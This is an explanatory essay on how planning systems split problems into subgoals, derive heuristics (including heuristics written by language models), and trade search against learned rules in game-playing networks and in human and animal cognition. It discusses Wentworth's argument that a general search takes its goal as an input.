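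A language model can derive a heuristic from a description of the problem. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, gave language models the formal description of a domain, two sample problems and example heuristics for two other domains. They asked each model 25 times for a heuristic written in Python and kept the one that solved the most training problems. An ordinary greedy search then used this heuristic on much larger problems. The largest Blocksworld problem had 29 blocks in training and 488 in the test. A bad heuristic could slow the search down but couldn't make it return an invalid plan.

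The heuristics written by DeepSeek R1 solved 373 of 720 test problems, while the FF heuristic solved 243 in the same slow, educational planner. They even beat h_add, which solved 324 in a highly optimised planner. The model's heuristic for Spanner assigns each loose nut the nearest unused spanner and adds a large penalty if there aren't enough spanners. It solved 70 of the 90 Spanner problems, while h_add and five other standard heuristics each solved 30, the same number as blind search.

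These gains are uneven. Excluding Spanner and Blocksworld, h_add solved 250 problems and the R1 heuristics solved 237, though h_add ran on a faster planner. In Floortile, where robots paint a grid of tiles, h_add solved 14 problems and R1's heuristic solved only four.

None of these Python heuristics is guaranteed to be admissible. Pereira and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write heuristics together with proofs of admissibility, which the proof assistant Lean checked. It succeeded in all 13 domains they tried, taking about 70 minutes and $17 per domain on average. For Spanner, with L loose nuts, C usable spanners in hand and D steps to the gate, its heuristic is

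h = L + max(0, L − C) + D.

A worker with three loose nuts to tighten and one spanner, four steps from the gate, needs at least nine actions: three to tighten the nuts, two to pick up more spanners and four to walk to the gate. If the spanners in hand and still ahead are fewer than the loose nuts, the search drops the state. Across ten competition domains, A* with the new heuristics found optimal plans for 281 of 900 problems, compared with 221 for Scorpion, a leading planner with general-purpose heuristics. On three domains that the researchers had kept private, so the model couldn't have seen them in training, the new heuristics led to optimal plans for 67 of 270 problems, compared with 51 for Scorpion.

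Each of these programs works for only one domain, so the general-purpose part is the language model that writes them. Gestrin and Seipp used language models to evolve heuristics that work in any domain, as h_add does. Their best one solved 368 of the 720 problems in the table above, 16 more than h_add. It was a variant of FF, which the models had probably memorised.

Language models can also write heuristics for problems that have no list of constraints to drop. In *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025), each problem is given as code that produces the possible next states. The code has no listed preconditions or deletes for a relaxation procedure to remove, but a language model can read it. The resulting planner often matched the best planners for problems with numerical quantities. This matters for general-purpose search because few everyday problems come with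 a list of facts and actions.

### Does a new goal need a new heuristic?

Generating a heuristic takes work, so it matters how much of that work a planner can reuse when its goal changes. A commenter on an earlier post, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, objected that heuristics for A* are extremely specific to the setting and the goal, so changing a system's goal would mean replacing its heuristic too. Wentworth answered that relaxation generates heuristics automatically, and that they depend largely on the environment rather than the goal.

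Wentworth's reason is that an environment imposes the same constraints on everything someone tries to do in it. A person with a crowded calendar does well to look for a free slot first, whether they are planning a workout, a meeting or a trip to the cinema. The habit would be much less useful to someone with plenty of free time, so its usefulness depends on the person's circumstances but hardly on what they want to do. He puts convergent subgoals in the same category. These are subgoals, such as gaining time or money, that help with many different final goals.

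The wall-free distance in the maze is goal-neutral in a slightly different sense. Its value changes whenever G moves, but the same formula applies, with G's position as an input. Each heuristic that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote likewise takes a problem's goals as input and works for a whole domain, but the goals within a domain are all of one kind. For example, the heuristic for a lift that delivers passengers counts those who haven't yet reached their floors. If the goal were to park the empty lift on the top floor, that heuristic would return zero everywhere.

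Another commenter on the same post used the chess program Stockfish to argue that this kind of specialisation is normal in strong systems. Stockfish combines a search, which could in principle serve any aim, with heuristics that estimate whether a position is likely to be won. If the aim were instead to maximise the number of pawns it ever has, those estimates would be useless, as would its endgame tables, which record the result of perfect play for positions with few pieces. (This aim is trivial if taken literally, since players start with eight pawns and can never gain one, but the same argument applies to keeping as many pawns as possible until move 60.) The commenter expected that finding equally good heuristics for the new aim would require a whole new learning process.

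This objection is right about chess. The rules, the move generator and the search algorithm carry over to the new aim, but much of Stockfish's strength comes from its evaluation of positions, which doesn't. The method for building endgame tables also carries over, since it works backwards from final positions and can use any scoring of them, but a program would have to recalculate the tables. Relaxation doesn't offer an easy replacement for the evaluation, because a program that ignored the opponent's replies would find a quick checkmate in most positions and could hardly tell good ones from bad.

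The commenter also argued that specialised heuristics multiply a system's speed instead of adding a little to it, so a general method couldn't compete. They gave the example of sorting a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order, which is far slower than quicksort. But quicksort works with any rule for comparing two items, and it gets its speed from structure that all sorting problems share. The example therefore fits Wentworth's claim better than it fits the objection.

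Wentworth accepted that most tasks have specialised heuristics much faster than a fully general method, but replied that systems built around them wouldn't have general intelligence, and that general systems pose most of the risk. The commenter answered that even a general system will be far better at some goals than at others, as people are. Both can be right, because a planner can have both general and goal-specific heuristics and lose only the goal-specific ones when its goal changes. Stockfish would lose most of its guidance if its goal changed. A shopper who has to collect a parcel instead of groceries can still use the calendar and the map, but no longer needs to consider the ice cream.

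## How a problem is split into smaller problems

Even with a good heuristic, a long plan can take too much computation to find all at once. The grocery shopper avoids this by finding a free slot first and then choosing a store. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon built the General Problem Solver (GPS), one of the first programs to split up many kinds of problems. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) gave an early account of it.

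### Means-ends analysis

GPS uses means-ends analysis. It compares the present state with the goal, finds a difference between them, and picks an operator (an action or permitted step) that reduces differences of that kind. If the operator's preconditions don't hold yet, GPS makes meeting them a new goal and applies the same method to it. Newell and Simon's everyday example was a parent taking a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car reduces, but the car's battery is flat. The parent now needs a working battery, a repair shop to supply it, and a telephone to call the shop.

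*General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, a summary for students of instructional design, reproduces a short run of the program on a logic problem. The program has to use a fixed set of rules to turn "R and (if not P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R".

1. R is on the left and should be on the right. One rule swaps the two sides of an "and", which gives "(if not P then Q) and R".
2. The part in brackets has an "if" where the goal has an "or". GPS considers a rule that turns "and" into "or", but the brackets contain no "and". Producing one would be no easier than the change GPS is trying to make, so it rejects this subgoal.
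3. Another rule turns "if not P then Q" into "P or Q", which gives "(P or Q) and R".
4. P and Q are in the wrong order. GPS swaps them, and the result matches the goal.

The run takes 16 goals because GPS sets a separate goal for each comparison, each use of a rule and each check of a rule's preconditions. GPS avoids loops by rejecting subgoals that are no easier than the goals they serve.

George Ernst and Newell reported in a 1969 book that they had applied GPS to eleven kinds of problem, including the Tower of Hanoi, simple integrals, measuring water with jugs, and ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. For each one, a person had to describe the states, list the operators, define the differences that mattered, rank them by difficulty, and supply a table showing which operators reduced which differences. *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (Ernst and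 Newell, 1967) covers how to write such descriptions.

That ranking can contain much of the insight into a problem. In the Tower of Hanoi, it should put the largest disc first, so that GPS works on getting that disc to its final peg, where it can stay while the smaller discs move. A solver that started with the smallest disc would have to move it again almost at once. The program's method was general, but it relied on people to specify what made each new problem hard.

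That was one reason GPS never progressed from puzzles to large practical problems. It also needed exact rules, which few practical problems have. And when the table didn't single out a good operator, GPS had to try the alternatives, whose number grew exponentially, as in any other search. Korf wrote in *Macro-Operators* (1985) that it had become "almost an axiom" of the field that powerful problem-solving needs a large amount of knowledge about the domain.

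### What subgoals save

Richard Korf worked out in 1987 how much a solver gains from knowing good subgoals. If subgoals divide the route into k equal segments, the solver can search each segment separately, so it checks only about k × b^(d/k) plans instead of b^d. For the earlier example of 10 choices at each of 20 steps, at a billion plans a second, the figures are:

| Segments | Steps in each | Plans to check | Time |
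|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10^20 | 3,000 years |
| 2 | 10 | 2 × 10^10 | 20 seconds |
| 4 | 5 | 4 × 10^5 | 0.4 milliseconds |

To split a problem this way, the solver has to know the subgoals already, and they have to lie on a workable route. They should also be evenly spaced, because if one segment is much longer than the others, it accounts for nearly all the plans the solver has to check. If three segments had two steps each and the last had fourteen, the solver would have to check about 10^14 plans, which would take more than a day.

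A short list of plausible subgoals is nearly as good for the solver as knowing the right ones. Suppose it has ten candidates for each of the three intermediate points and only one combination works. There are 220 possible segments between neighbouring points, so searching them all means checking 2.2 × 10^7 plans, which still takes only a fiftieth of a second.

A goal often has several parts, such as having bread and having milk, and each part can serve as a subgoal. Lipovetzky and Geffner's *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* presents a planner that searches until it has achieved one more part of the goal, then starts a new search from there. Each search is blind, but in the simplest version it discards any state that doesn't make some fact true for the first time in that search. With a hundred facts, it keeps at most about a hundred states out of a possible 10^30. A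 less strict version also keeps states where two facts are true together for the first time, which raises the limit to about 5,000. In many standard planning domains, searches this small are enough to reach any single part of the goal. They can still fail on the goal as a whole, because achieving one part can get in the way of another.

### Subgoals that interfere

The best-known example of interference is the Sussman anomaly, from Gerald Sussman's work in the early 1970s. Blocks A and B are on a table, and block C is on A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, and only one block can move at a time.

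A solver that starts with "A on B" moves C off A to the table, then puts A on B. It then has to take A off again to get B onto C. A solver that starts with "B on C" achieves that in one move, but A is then at the bottom of a stack of three, which the solver has to take apart to reach it. The shortest solution has three moves: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B. The first and last moves serve "A on B" and the middle one serves "B on C", so a planner that finishes one subgoal before starting the other can't find this solution.

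Sussman's program HACKER, the subject of his thesis *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition*, first assumed that subgoals didn't affect each other, then repaired the plan when they did. Korf points out that in the blocks problem, the conflict comes from the choice of subgoals, not from the blocks themselves. If the solver adds "C on the table" as a subgoal and builds from the bottom up, it never has to undo anything. Korf calls subgoals serialisable if a solver can achieve them in some order without undoing an earlier one. GPS's version of means-ends analysis works only on serialisable subgoals.

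Rubik's Cube is harder to split into parts that can be solved one after another. Once one face is finished, most ways of continuing break it up, and every published method that Korf knew of temporarily undoes finished parts. Searching the standard cube exhaustively instead would take an average of 700,000 years at a million twists a second.

Obvious heuristics don't help either. Korf tested four on the smaller 2×2×2 cube, which has only 3,674,160 states, so that he could compute every state's true distance from the solution. One heuristic counted the pieces already in place, and another added up the moves each piece would need on its own. For almost every score, the states with that score averaged about 8.8 moves from the solution, give or take 10 per cent. The states that looked closest to being solved were slightly further away than average.

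### Storing answers

Korf's method stores sequences of moves, which he called macro-operators. Each sequence may disturb pieces that are already in place, but it ends with those pieces restored and one more in place. The solver places the pieces in a set order, looking up the sequence for each piece's current position.

The table is small because its size is a sum, while the number of states is a product. In the eight-tile sliding puzzle, the gap can be in any of nine squares, the first tile in any of the remaining eight, and so on. This gives 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 181,440 solvable states, but only 9 + 8 + 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 42 table entries. Korf's program finds all the entries in a single search backwards from the solved state, which takes roughly as long as solving one scrambled puzzle without the table. The solutions found with the table are longer than necessary, but never exceed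 the length of the shortest solution multiplied by the number of subgoals.

In 1997 Korf used stored answers in a different way to find the shortest solutions to the full cube. He considered only the eight corner pieces, which have about 88 million arrangements, and stored the number of moves needed to solve each arrangement. This is a relaxation of the full puzzle, so the stored number is an admissible heuristic. Combined with similar tables for some of the edge pieces, it was accurate enough to guide a search to optimal solutions. The size of the corner table fits his 1985 prediction that any useful heuristic for the cube would probably be complex.

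Caching means storing the answers to subproblems that recur. Wentworth distinguishes it from heuristics because it mostly speeds up a search without steering it. He expects it to help with a wide range of goals because convergent subgoals come up repeatedly. A person who has worked out the quickest way to the station can reuse that route in every plan that involves a train, as long as the road stays open.

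### Planning in outline first

Solving a simplified problem can also produce subgoals. Relaxation uses the cost of the simplified problem's solution as an estimate, but a planner can use the solution itself as an outline. *Planning in a Hierarchy of Abstraction Spaces* (Sacerdoti, 1974) describes ABSTRIPS, a program that does this by ranking the preconditions of actions by importance and at first ignoring all but the most important. For a robot moving boxes between rooms, the outline might list the rooms to pass through. Each stage then becomes a subgoal at the next level, where the planner works out which doors to open.

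Craig Knoblock's *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* proves that, under ideal conditions, planning in outline can reduce an exponential amount of search to a linear amount, a saving as large as Korf's arithmetic suggests. The Tower of Hanoi comes close to this ideal. With only the largest disc, the plan is a single move. Adding the next disc means inserting one move before that and one after it, and so on down to the smallest disc. The finished plan is still very long, but the planner spends hardly any time on moves it doesn't use.

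The ideal conditions are demanding, and Knoblock acknowledged that they would be difficult to guarantee. Backstrom and Jonsson (1995), in *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient*, showed how badly an outline can go wrong. Their example amounts to a row of switches arranged in pairs, all off, where the goal is to turn on the last pair. One switch in each pair, call it the red one, moves only when both switches in the previous pair are off. The other, the blue one, moves only when both are on. (The switches in the first pair move freely.)

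A sensible planner turns on the last red switch first, while all the earlier switches are off. It then turns on the previous pair the same way, and finally the last blue switch. With 40 switches, this takes 40 steps. If the outline deals with the last blue switch first, the planner must turn on the previous pair, flip the blue switch, and turn the previous pair off again before it can flip the red one. The same thing happens at each earlier pair, so the work doubles each time and the plan has 2,097,150 steps.

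The two outlines differ only in the order of the switches within each pair, and Knoblock's program for generating outlines could produce either. Choosing the best order is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. An ordinary planner using a standard heuristic and no outline solves the switch problem easily. Abstraction therefore carries a risk, because whether it helps depends on the structure of the problem. It usually helps when details such as doors rarely affect the main route.

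### Why splitting problems favours a retargetable search

All these methods create new goals while they work. Wentworth concludes from this that a general-purpose search must take its goal as an input, because it calls on itself to solve subproblems. For example, a driver planning a route from Los Angeles to Seattle may first look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento. The same method can find this route if it accepts Sacramento as a destination. Wentworth adds that one retargetable search takes less space to describe than a separate procedure for every subproblem.

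In the logic run, the General Problem Solver (GPS) used the same method to transform one expression into another whether the target was the final formula or a rule's precondition. GPS had the ability to change targets from the start, because it couldn't have solved any problem without it.

The argument holds for a search that solves its subproblems by searching, but some systems that split up problems solve the parts in other ways. Korf's solver splits the task of solving a Rubik's Cube into subgoals and looks up a stored sequence of moves for each. Once the table of sequences has been built, the solver doesn't search at all, and the table leads to only one solved state. The argument also shows only that a search must accept goals as varied as its subproblems. A route planner that calls itself must accept any town on the map as a goal, but it never has to accept a goal like persuading a landlord.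 Everyday projects have much more varied subproblems. Organising a conference involves booking rooms, calming a speaker and fixing a projector, so a planner that used one method for all of these would need to accept very different goals.

### How people plan

Wentworth mainly cites people as evidence that such a planner can exist. He describes a colleague who did many unrelated jobs decently over a couple of years, most of them only once. Newell and Simon intended GPS as a theory of human thinking and checked it against what volunteers said aloud while solving problems.

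The theory did fairly well on puzzles. In the river crossing, three missionaries and three cannibals share a boat for two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. At one point two people have to row back, which looks like a step away from the goal. Psychologists in the 1970s found that people slow down and make mistakes there, as one would expect if they choose moves that reduce the difference from the goal. In *Problem Solving and Learning*, Anderson (1993) argued that means-ends analysis could describe human cognition in general if theorists also accounted for the effects of practice. But according to Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, the research programme had lost its influence by then, and psychologists had largely stopped inferring strategies from what people said.

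*Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Carlos Correa, Mark Ho and colleagues, 2023) examines how people pick subgoals. In the experiment, 806 participants learned to find their way around networks of eight connected places, using 30 networks drawn at random, and were asked which places they would aim for on the way to a destination. A theory in which people choose subgoals to save planning effort predicted the answers better than two rival accounts of what makes a good subgoal. The best predictor was a simple rule that picks the place lying on the largest number of shortest routes between other places.

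That rule gives nearly the same subgoals as the effort-saving theory but takes much less work to apply. It also depends on the map rather than on any one trip, so the subgoals people chose would be useful for many destinations. This fits Wentworth's claim that good guidance depends more on the environment than on the goal.

People also cut their searches short. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Quentin Huys and colleagues (2012) used a task with six states and two possible moves from each. Every move won or lost a known amount, and participants planned up to eight moves ahead, which gives 256 possible sequences at the longest length. Some moves carried a large loss of 70, 100 or 140, depending on the group. Participants tended to stop considering a sequence as soon as it ran into the large loss. They did this even in the group where the loss was only 70, although the best sequences there often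 went through it to reach a gain of 140. This pruning saves effort, but it looks more like a reflex than a judgement about which branches are worth exploring.

In 2015, Huys and colleagues studied this kind of task again and found that people divided long sequences of moves into subgoals in a way that saved nearly as much computation as possible. The participants also came to reuse favourite sequences, much as Korf's program did.

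Early evidence on whether experts look further ahead was mixed. Adriaan de Groot's studies of chess players in the 1940s found that grandmasters searched hardly any deeper than weaker players. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (Bas van Opheusden and colleagues, 2023) measured search depth in a game where players try to get four pieces in a row on a board of four squares by nine, which has about 10^16 possible positions. Van Opheusden's team fitted players' moves with a computer model that scores positions by the patterns of pieces on the board, explores the most promising moves first and drops the poor ones. The model also predicted how long players took and where they looked. It showed stronger players searching deeper, both in the laboratory and among about 1.2 million people who played on their phones. The depth is inferred from the model, but the match with eye movements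 strongly suggests that players were searching to some extent.

These experiments support the claim that people search, and use subgoals, pruning and stored answers to keep the search small. They provide much less evidence that this search is general, since each experiment gave people a single kind of goal in a small artificial world. The best evidence for the range of human goals is still everyday life, including cases like Wentworth's colleague.

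### Culture or search

Vendrov disputes the everyday evidence that individual humans are especially good at searching or optimising. In the comments on *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, he argues that people owe their success to language and imitation, which let them accumulate knowledge and coordinate on a huge scale.

There is good evidence that people's advantage in solving problems comes partly from learning from others. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same set of tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantities and tools, and much better on social tasks such as learning from a demonstration. Children of that age can't yet plan a trip to the shops, so the result doesn't settle how adults compare. Similarly, most people who can solve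 a Rubik's Cube learned the sequences from someone else, and few would have found them alone.

The reply to Vendrov in the same thread was that culture is obviously important to human abilities, but search can be important too. The claim that search is useful doesn't depend on humans being better at it than other animals.

Human achievements such as cities and vaccines are poor evidence of how much a single mind can find by searching, because each generation starts with the stored answers of earlier ones. Culture also supplies many of the good subgoals that Korf assumes in his arithmetic. A cook planning a dinner for twelve can learn from others that sauces can be made the day before. But no tradition contains a plan for this particular dinner, with one oven, two vegetarians and a guest who is always late. The cook has to make that plan from familiar pieces, and can plan a house move the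 same way the following week.

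## How search and learned rules substitute for each other

A cook who gives a dinner for twelve every month soon stops planning most of it, because last month's plan has become a routine. The routine also leaves the cook less to think through when a guest is allergic to nuts. Programs that play board games combine search and learning in a similar way, and researchers have measured how much search a given amount of training can replace.

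### The AlphaZero loop

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses both outputs to explore possible continuations, and it usually finds much better moves than the network would choose alone. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's results. This makes the next search stronger, and its results improve the network again.

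The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, consists of many short simulations. Each one starts at the current position and follows moves until it reaches a position that the search hasn't yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program includes the value in a running average for every move along the way. At each step of a simulation, the program picks the move a with the highest

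Q(a) + c × P(a) × √(total visits) / (1 + N(a)).

Here Q(a) is the average value found so far after move a, P(a) is the network's probability for the move, and N(a) is the number of simulations that have tried it. The total visits are the sum of N(a) over all moves in the position. The constant c sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried.

Suppose c is 1 and 100 simulations have passed through a position with three legal moves. Values run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

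| Move | P | N | Q | Second term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.6 × 10 / 81 = 0.07 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.30 | 19 | 0.45 | 0.3 × 10 / 20 = 0.15 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 × 10 / 2 = 0.50 | 0.55 |

A has the better average, but the next simulation tries B because the search has tried B much less often. If this simulation reaches a position worth 0.85, B's average rises to 0.47 and the following simulation tries B again. If the position is worth −0.35, B's average falls to 0.41 and the search goes back to A.

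AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move during training. If they ended up divided 600, 960 and 40 between the three moves, training would push the network's probabilities from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 towards 0.375, 0.60 and 0.025. It would also push the network's value for the position towards the final result of the game. Formally, training minimises

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

plus a small penalty on large network weights. Here z is the result of the game, v the value the network predicted, π(a) the share of simulations that tried move a, and p(a) the network's probability for it. The next time a similar position comes up, the network is likelier to suggest B straight away, so the search can spend more of its simulations on what happens after B.

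DeepMind then applied almost the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that it lost none of 100 chess games against the 2016 world-champion version of Stockfish. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million. The programs ran on different hardware, and a neural network takes much longer to evaluate a position, so the ratio exaggerates the difference in computation. But AlphaZero clearly needed to examine far fewer positions, because its network was better at picking out the ones that mattered.

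The method is more general than the networks it produces. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and a network trained for chess can't play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out.

### How much search is worth

DeepMind tested AlphaGo Zero's final network without search, by having it play its most probable move, and it achieved an Elo rating of 3,055. On the Elo scale, a player 200 points ahead of an opponent should score about 75 per cent. With search and five seconds per move, the same network reached 5,185. The network alone was almost as strong as the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which was rated 3,144 and had used search to beat the European champion. So the network had learned much of what earlier searches had found, but a new search still added more than 2,000 points.

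*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a similar pattern from a much smaller project. Its network reached a rating of 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The gains shrank as the search grew, and the last tenfold increase added only 137 points. A smaller network trained to imitate the first reached 2,873 with 100,000 searches, about 240 points below the original with 10,000. Each search takes less computation with the smaller network, but ten times as many searches didn't make up for its poorer evaluations.

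In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much search could be replaced by extra training in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and try to connect opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes, saved copies at many stages of training, and had them play with different amounts of search. On a nine-by-nine board, ten times as much computation in training let a network play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the computation in search. Further training could keep replacing search until the search had shrunk to a single position.

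Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same gain in strength, and was surprised that one could replace the other at such an even rate. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve the network's play across all the positions it might meet. The exact rate may be specific to Hex on small boards, where the best networks already played about as well as a perfect player.

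### Chess without search

If training can replace search, a network trained on enough search results might not need to search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested this in chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had the chess engine Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would take a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these evaluations.

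The network scores every legal move, typically about 30, and plays the one with the highest score. It compares candidates, as Vendrov's definition of search requires, but no outside code explores what might happen later in the game. Whether the network itself looks ahead is a separate question. Memorisation can't explain its success, because nearly every chess game soon reaches a new position. The network solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, and only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in its training data.

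The network's rating in fast games on Lichess was 2,895 against humans, which the researchers described as grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. They also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method. The tournament ratings show how much those two programs depend on search:

| Program | Policy network only | Value network only | With 400 simulations |
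|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Ruoss and colleagues' network scored 2,299 in this tournament, while Stockfish scored 2,711 using 50 milliseconds per move, the same as in the training data. The network had learned to approximate Stockfish's evaluations well, but it was still about 400 points weaker.

Searchless networks have improved since then. The strongest is now a version of Leela's network built on the Chessformer design, which represents each square of the board separately. Wizwand's *Chess Playing Strength on Chess Tournament*, a May 2026 benchmark table, rates it at 2,466 on a scale where Ruoss and colleagues' network again has 2,299. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, call such networks master strength and avoid the word "grandmaster". They point out that almost all the evidence from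 play against humans comes from fast online games, and that nobody has tested these networks in games with long time limits.

Miłosz and colleagues also argue that imitating a search is an imperfect way to learn to play without one. The search's visit counts are only a rough guide to the best move for a player that can't search. The training games also come from a stronger player, so their positions differ from those a searchless network reaches. When Chessformer failed a puzzle, the right move was its second choice 71 per cent of the time. Further training by self-play without search raised its puzzle accuracy from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent and left its playing strength about the same or slightly better. A version trained only on puzzles improved most at puzzles but lost about 260 rating points in actual games.

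The best chess programs still search. In April 2026, Stockfish and Leela were rated 3,652 and 3,444 on a list for chess programs, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), though these ratings aren't comparable with the tournament ratings. Better networks have made search programs stronger too. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that its new design added over 100 points to Leela with search, and that Leela went on to beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments.

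### Rules that work far outside their training range

*Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner, 2026) gives an example of learned rules that work on problems unlike those they were trained on, where such rules are usually criticised for failing. The method uses a loop like AlphaZero's, but with a version of A* in place of Monte Carlo tree search. A network estimates how many steps remain after each possible action, and the search uses those estimates as its heuristic. The plans and dead ends found by the search then become training data for the network.

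Each of the ten domains in the 2023 planning competition had its own network, trained on 70 problems from that domain. As in the tests of heuristics written by language models, the largest Blocksworld problem had 29 blocks in training and 488 in the test. The competition's sample solutions have 102 steps for the hardest training problem and 1,786 for the hardest test problem. The Blocksworld network solved all 90 test problems without search, by taking the action it scored highest at every step.

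Adding search at test time often made the results worse. The table compares the network alone, the same network guiding a search, and LAMA, a planner that uses general-purpose heuristics and no training.

| Domain | Network alone | Network with search | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 100% | 79% | 61% |
| Spanner | 100% | 27% | 33% |
| Transport | 73% | 57% | 77% |
| Satellite | 61% | 33% | 100% |
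| Rovers | 24% | 11% | 79% |
| Floortile | 20% | 28% | 13% |
| Sokoban | 14% | 32% | 44% |

One reason is that large problems offer an enormous number of actions. In the domain Childsnack, the hardest test problem has about 47 million possible first actions, and the search was limited to 10,000 expansions or one hour per problem. The other reason is that the network was better at ranking the actions available in one situation than at comparing situations. Acting without search only required ranking actions. A* also has to decide which of many partial plans to extend, so it performs worse when the estimates for different situations aren't comparable. On the training problems, the estimates were good enough to lead the search almost straight to the goal, but as problems grew, they became unreliable much sooner than the rankings did.

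The Blocksworld result shows that learned rules can work outside their training range, although the large problems were unfamiliar mainly in size. A simple strategy solves Blocksworld with any number of blocks: put the misplaced blocks on the table, then build the towers from the bottom up. The network's design made it easy to learn something that would work on larger problems, because it represents a problem as relations between objects and handles each relation in the same way however many objects there are. This representation explains much of the success, since a similar network trained without A* by another team's method solved 98 per cent of the same Blocksworld problems. In Spanner, the researchers suspect that the network learned to pick up every spanner it passed, which is wasteful but works in a corridor of any length.

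Sokoban probably has no such shortcut, since solving it in general is PSPACE-complete. On a separate set of 1,000 small Sokoban levels, the network solved 681 alone and all 1,000 with search, which expanded only 207 nodes on average. The loop can also fail to start, as it did on the 24-tile sliding puzzle. The search never found a solution during training, so the network had no successes to learn from and solved nothing in the test.

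What a network learns also affects how far it generalises. Gupta, Pallagani and colleagues (2026), in *On Sample-Efficient Generalized Planning via Learned Transition Models*, found that in several domains, networks trained to predict the next state succeeded more often outside their training range than networks trained to predict a sequence of actions, and did so with much less training data. In the terms used here, a learned world model generalised better than a learned rule.

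More accurately, learned rules fail where no compact rule covers the new cases, or where one exists but training didn't find it. None of these results shows a network pursuing a new kind of goal. For example, the Blocksworld network can build any arrangement of blocks, but it cannot deliver a parcel.

### Planning and habit in the brain

Neuroscientists draw a similar distinction between model-based and habitual control. Model-based control predicts the outcome of each action and uses those predictions to choose. Habitual control relies on a stored value for each action, built up from past rewards. The lever-pressing experiments distinguish the two because spoiling the food immediately changes the predicted outcome but not the stored value.

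Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain relies on whichever system, model-based control or stored values, gives the less uncertain estimates. Model-based control makes good use of limited experience, since a single new fact about the food can change the choice of every action that leads to it. But looking many steps ahead takes too much computation to do exactly, and the errors from cutting it short remain however much experience the animal has. Stored values start out poor, because a reward only gradually changes the values of actions taken long before it, but they become accurate with enough practice. The theory therefore predicts planning early in training and habit later.

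This matches several findings in rats. Heavily trained rats, unlike moderately trained ones, often keep pressing the lever after the food is spoiled. Rats that have learned two actions for two different foods tend to stay sensitive to the change even after long training, according to the theory because stored values need more experience in a more complicated task. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region, keeps heavily trained rats sensitive to the change, and damage to part of the prefrontal cortex can make moderately trained rats act as if from habit.

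People seem to use both systems at once. In a 2011 experiment by Daw and colleagues, participants made a first choice that usually led to one set of options and occasionally to another, then made a second choice for money. If the unusual set comes up and pays off, someone acting from habit will tend to repeat the first choice because a reward followed it, while someone who plans will switch because the other first choice is more likely to lead back to that set. The participants' choices showed both tendencies.

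The shift to habit with practice is harder to produce in people than in rats. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that extra training failed to make people's responses more habitual in five experiments. The tasks may have been too short or too artificial to form real habits, but the result makes that part of the theory less certain for humans.

Daw, Niv and Dayan's account compares how accurate the two systems are, but planning also takes time. In 2011 Mehdi Keramati, Amir Dezfouli and Payam Piray proposed that an animal plans only when the expected improvement in its choice is worth more than the reward it could collect in the time planning takes.

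### When each pays

Learning saves computation overall when similar problems recur often enough to make up for the computation spent on training. Jones's exchange rate gives a rough estimate of how often. Suppose that training a Hex network takes as much computation as the searches for a million moves. Training it ten times as long adds the equivalent of nine million searches and cuts the computation for each later search by fourteen fifteenths. The extra training therefore breaks even after about 9.6 million moves. For a single difficult position, more search takes far less computation than more training.

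The time allowed for each decision can determine whether to use search or learned rules, regardless of the total computation each requires. A driver who has to brake for a child has no time to compare plans and must rely on a rule learned in advance. When a few seconds are available, search can improve decisions a great deal. The small chess project's network gained almost 1,600 points from 100,000 searches, which took an estimated five seconds or less per move on a consumer graphics card. Because the gains from search shrink as it continues, better training eventually helps more than extra time.

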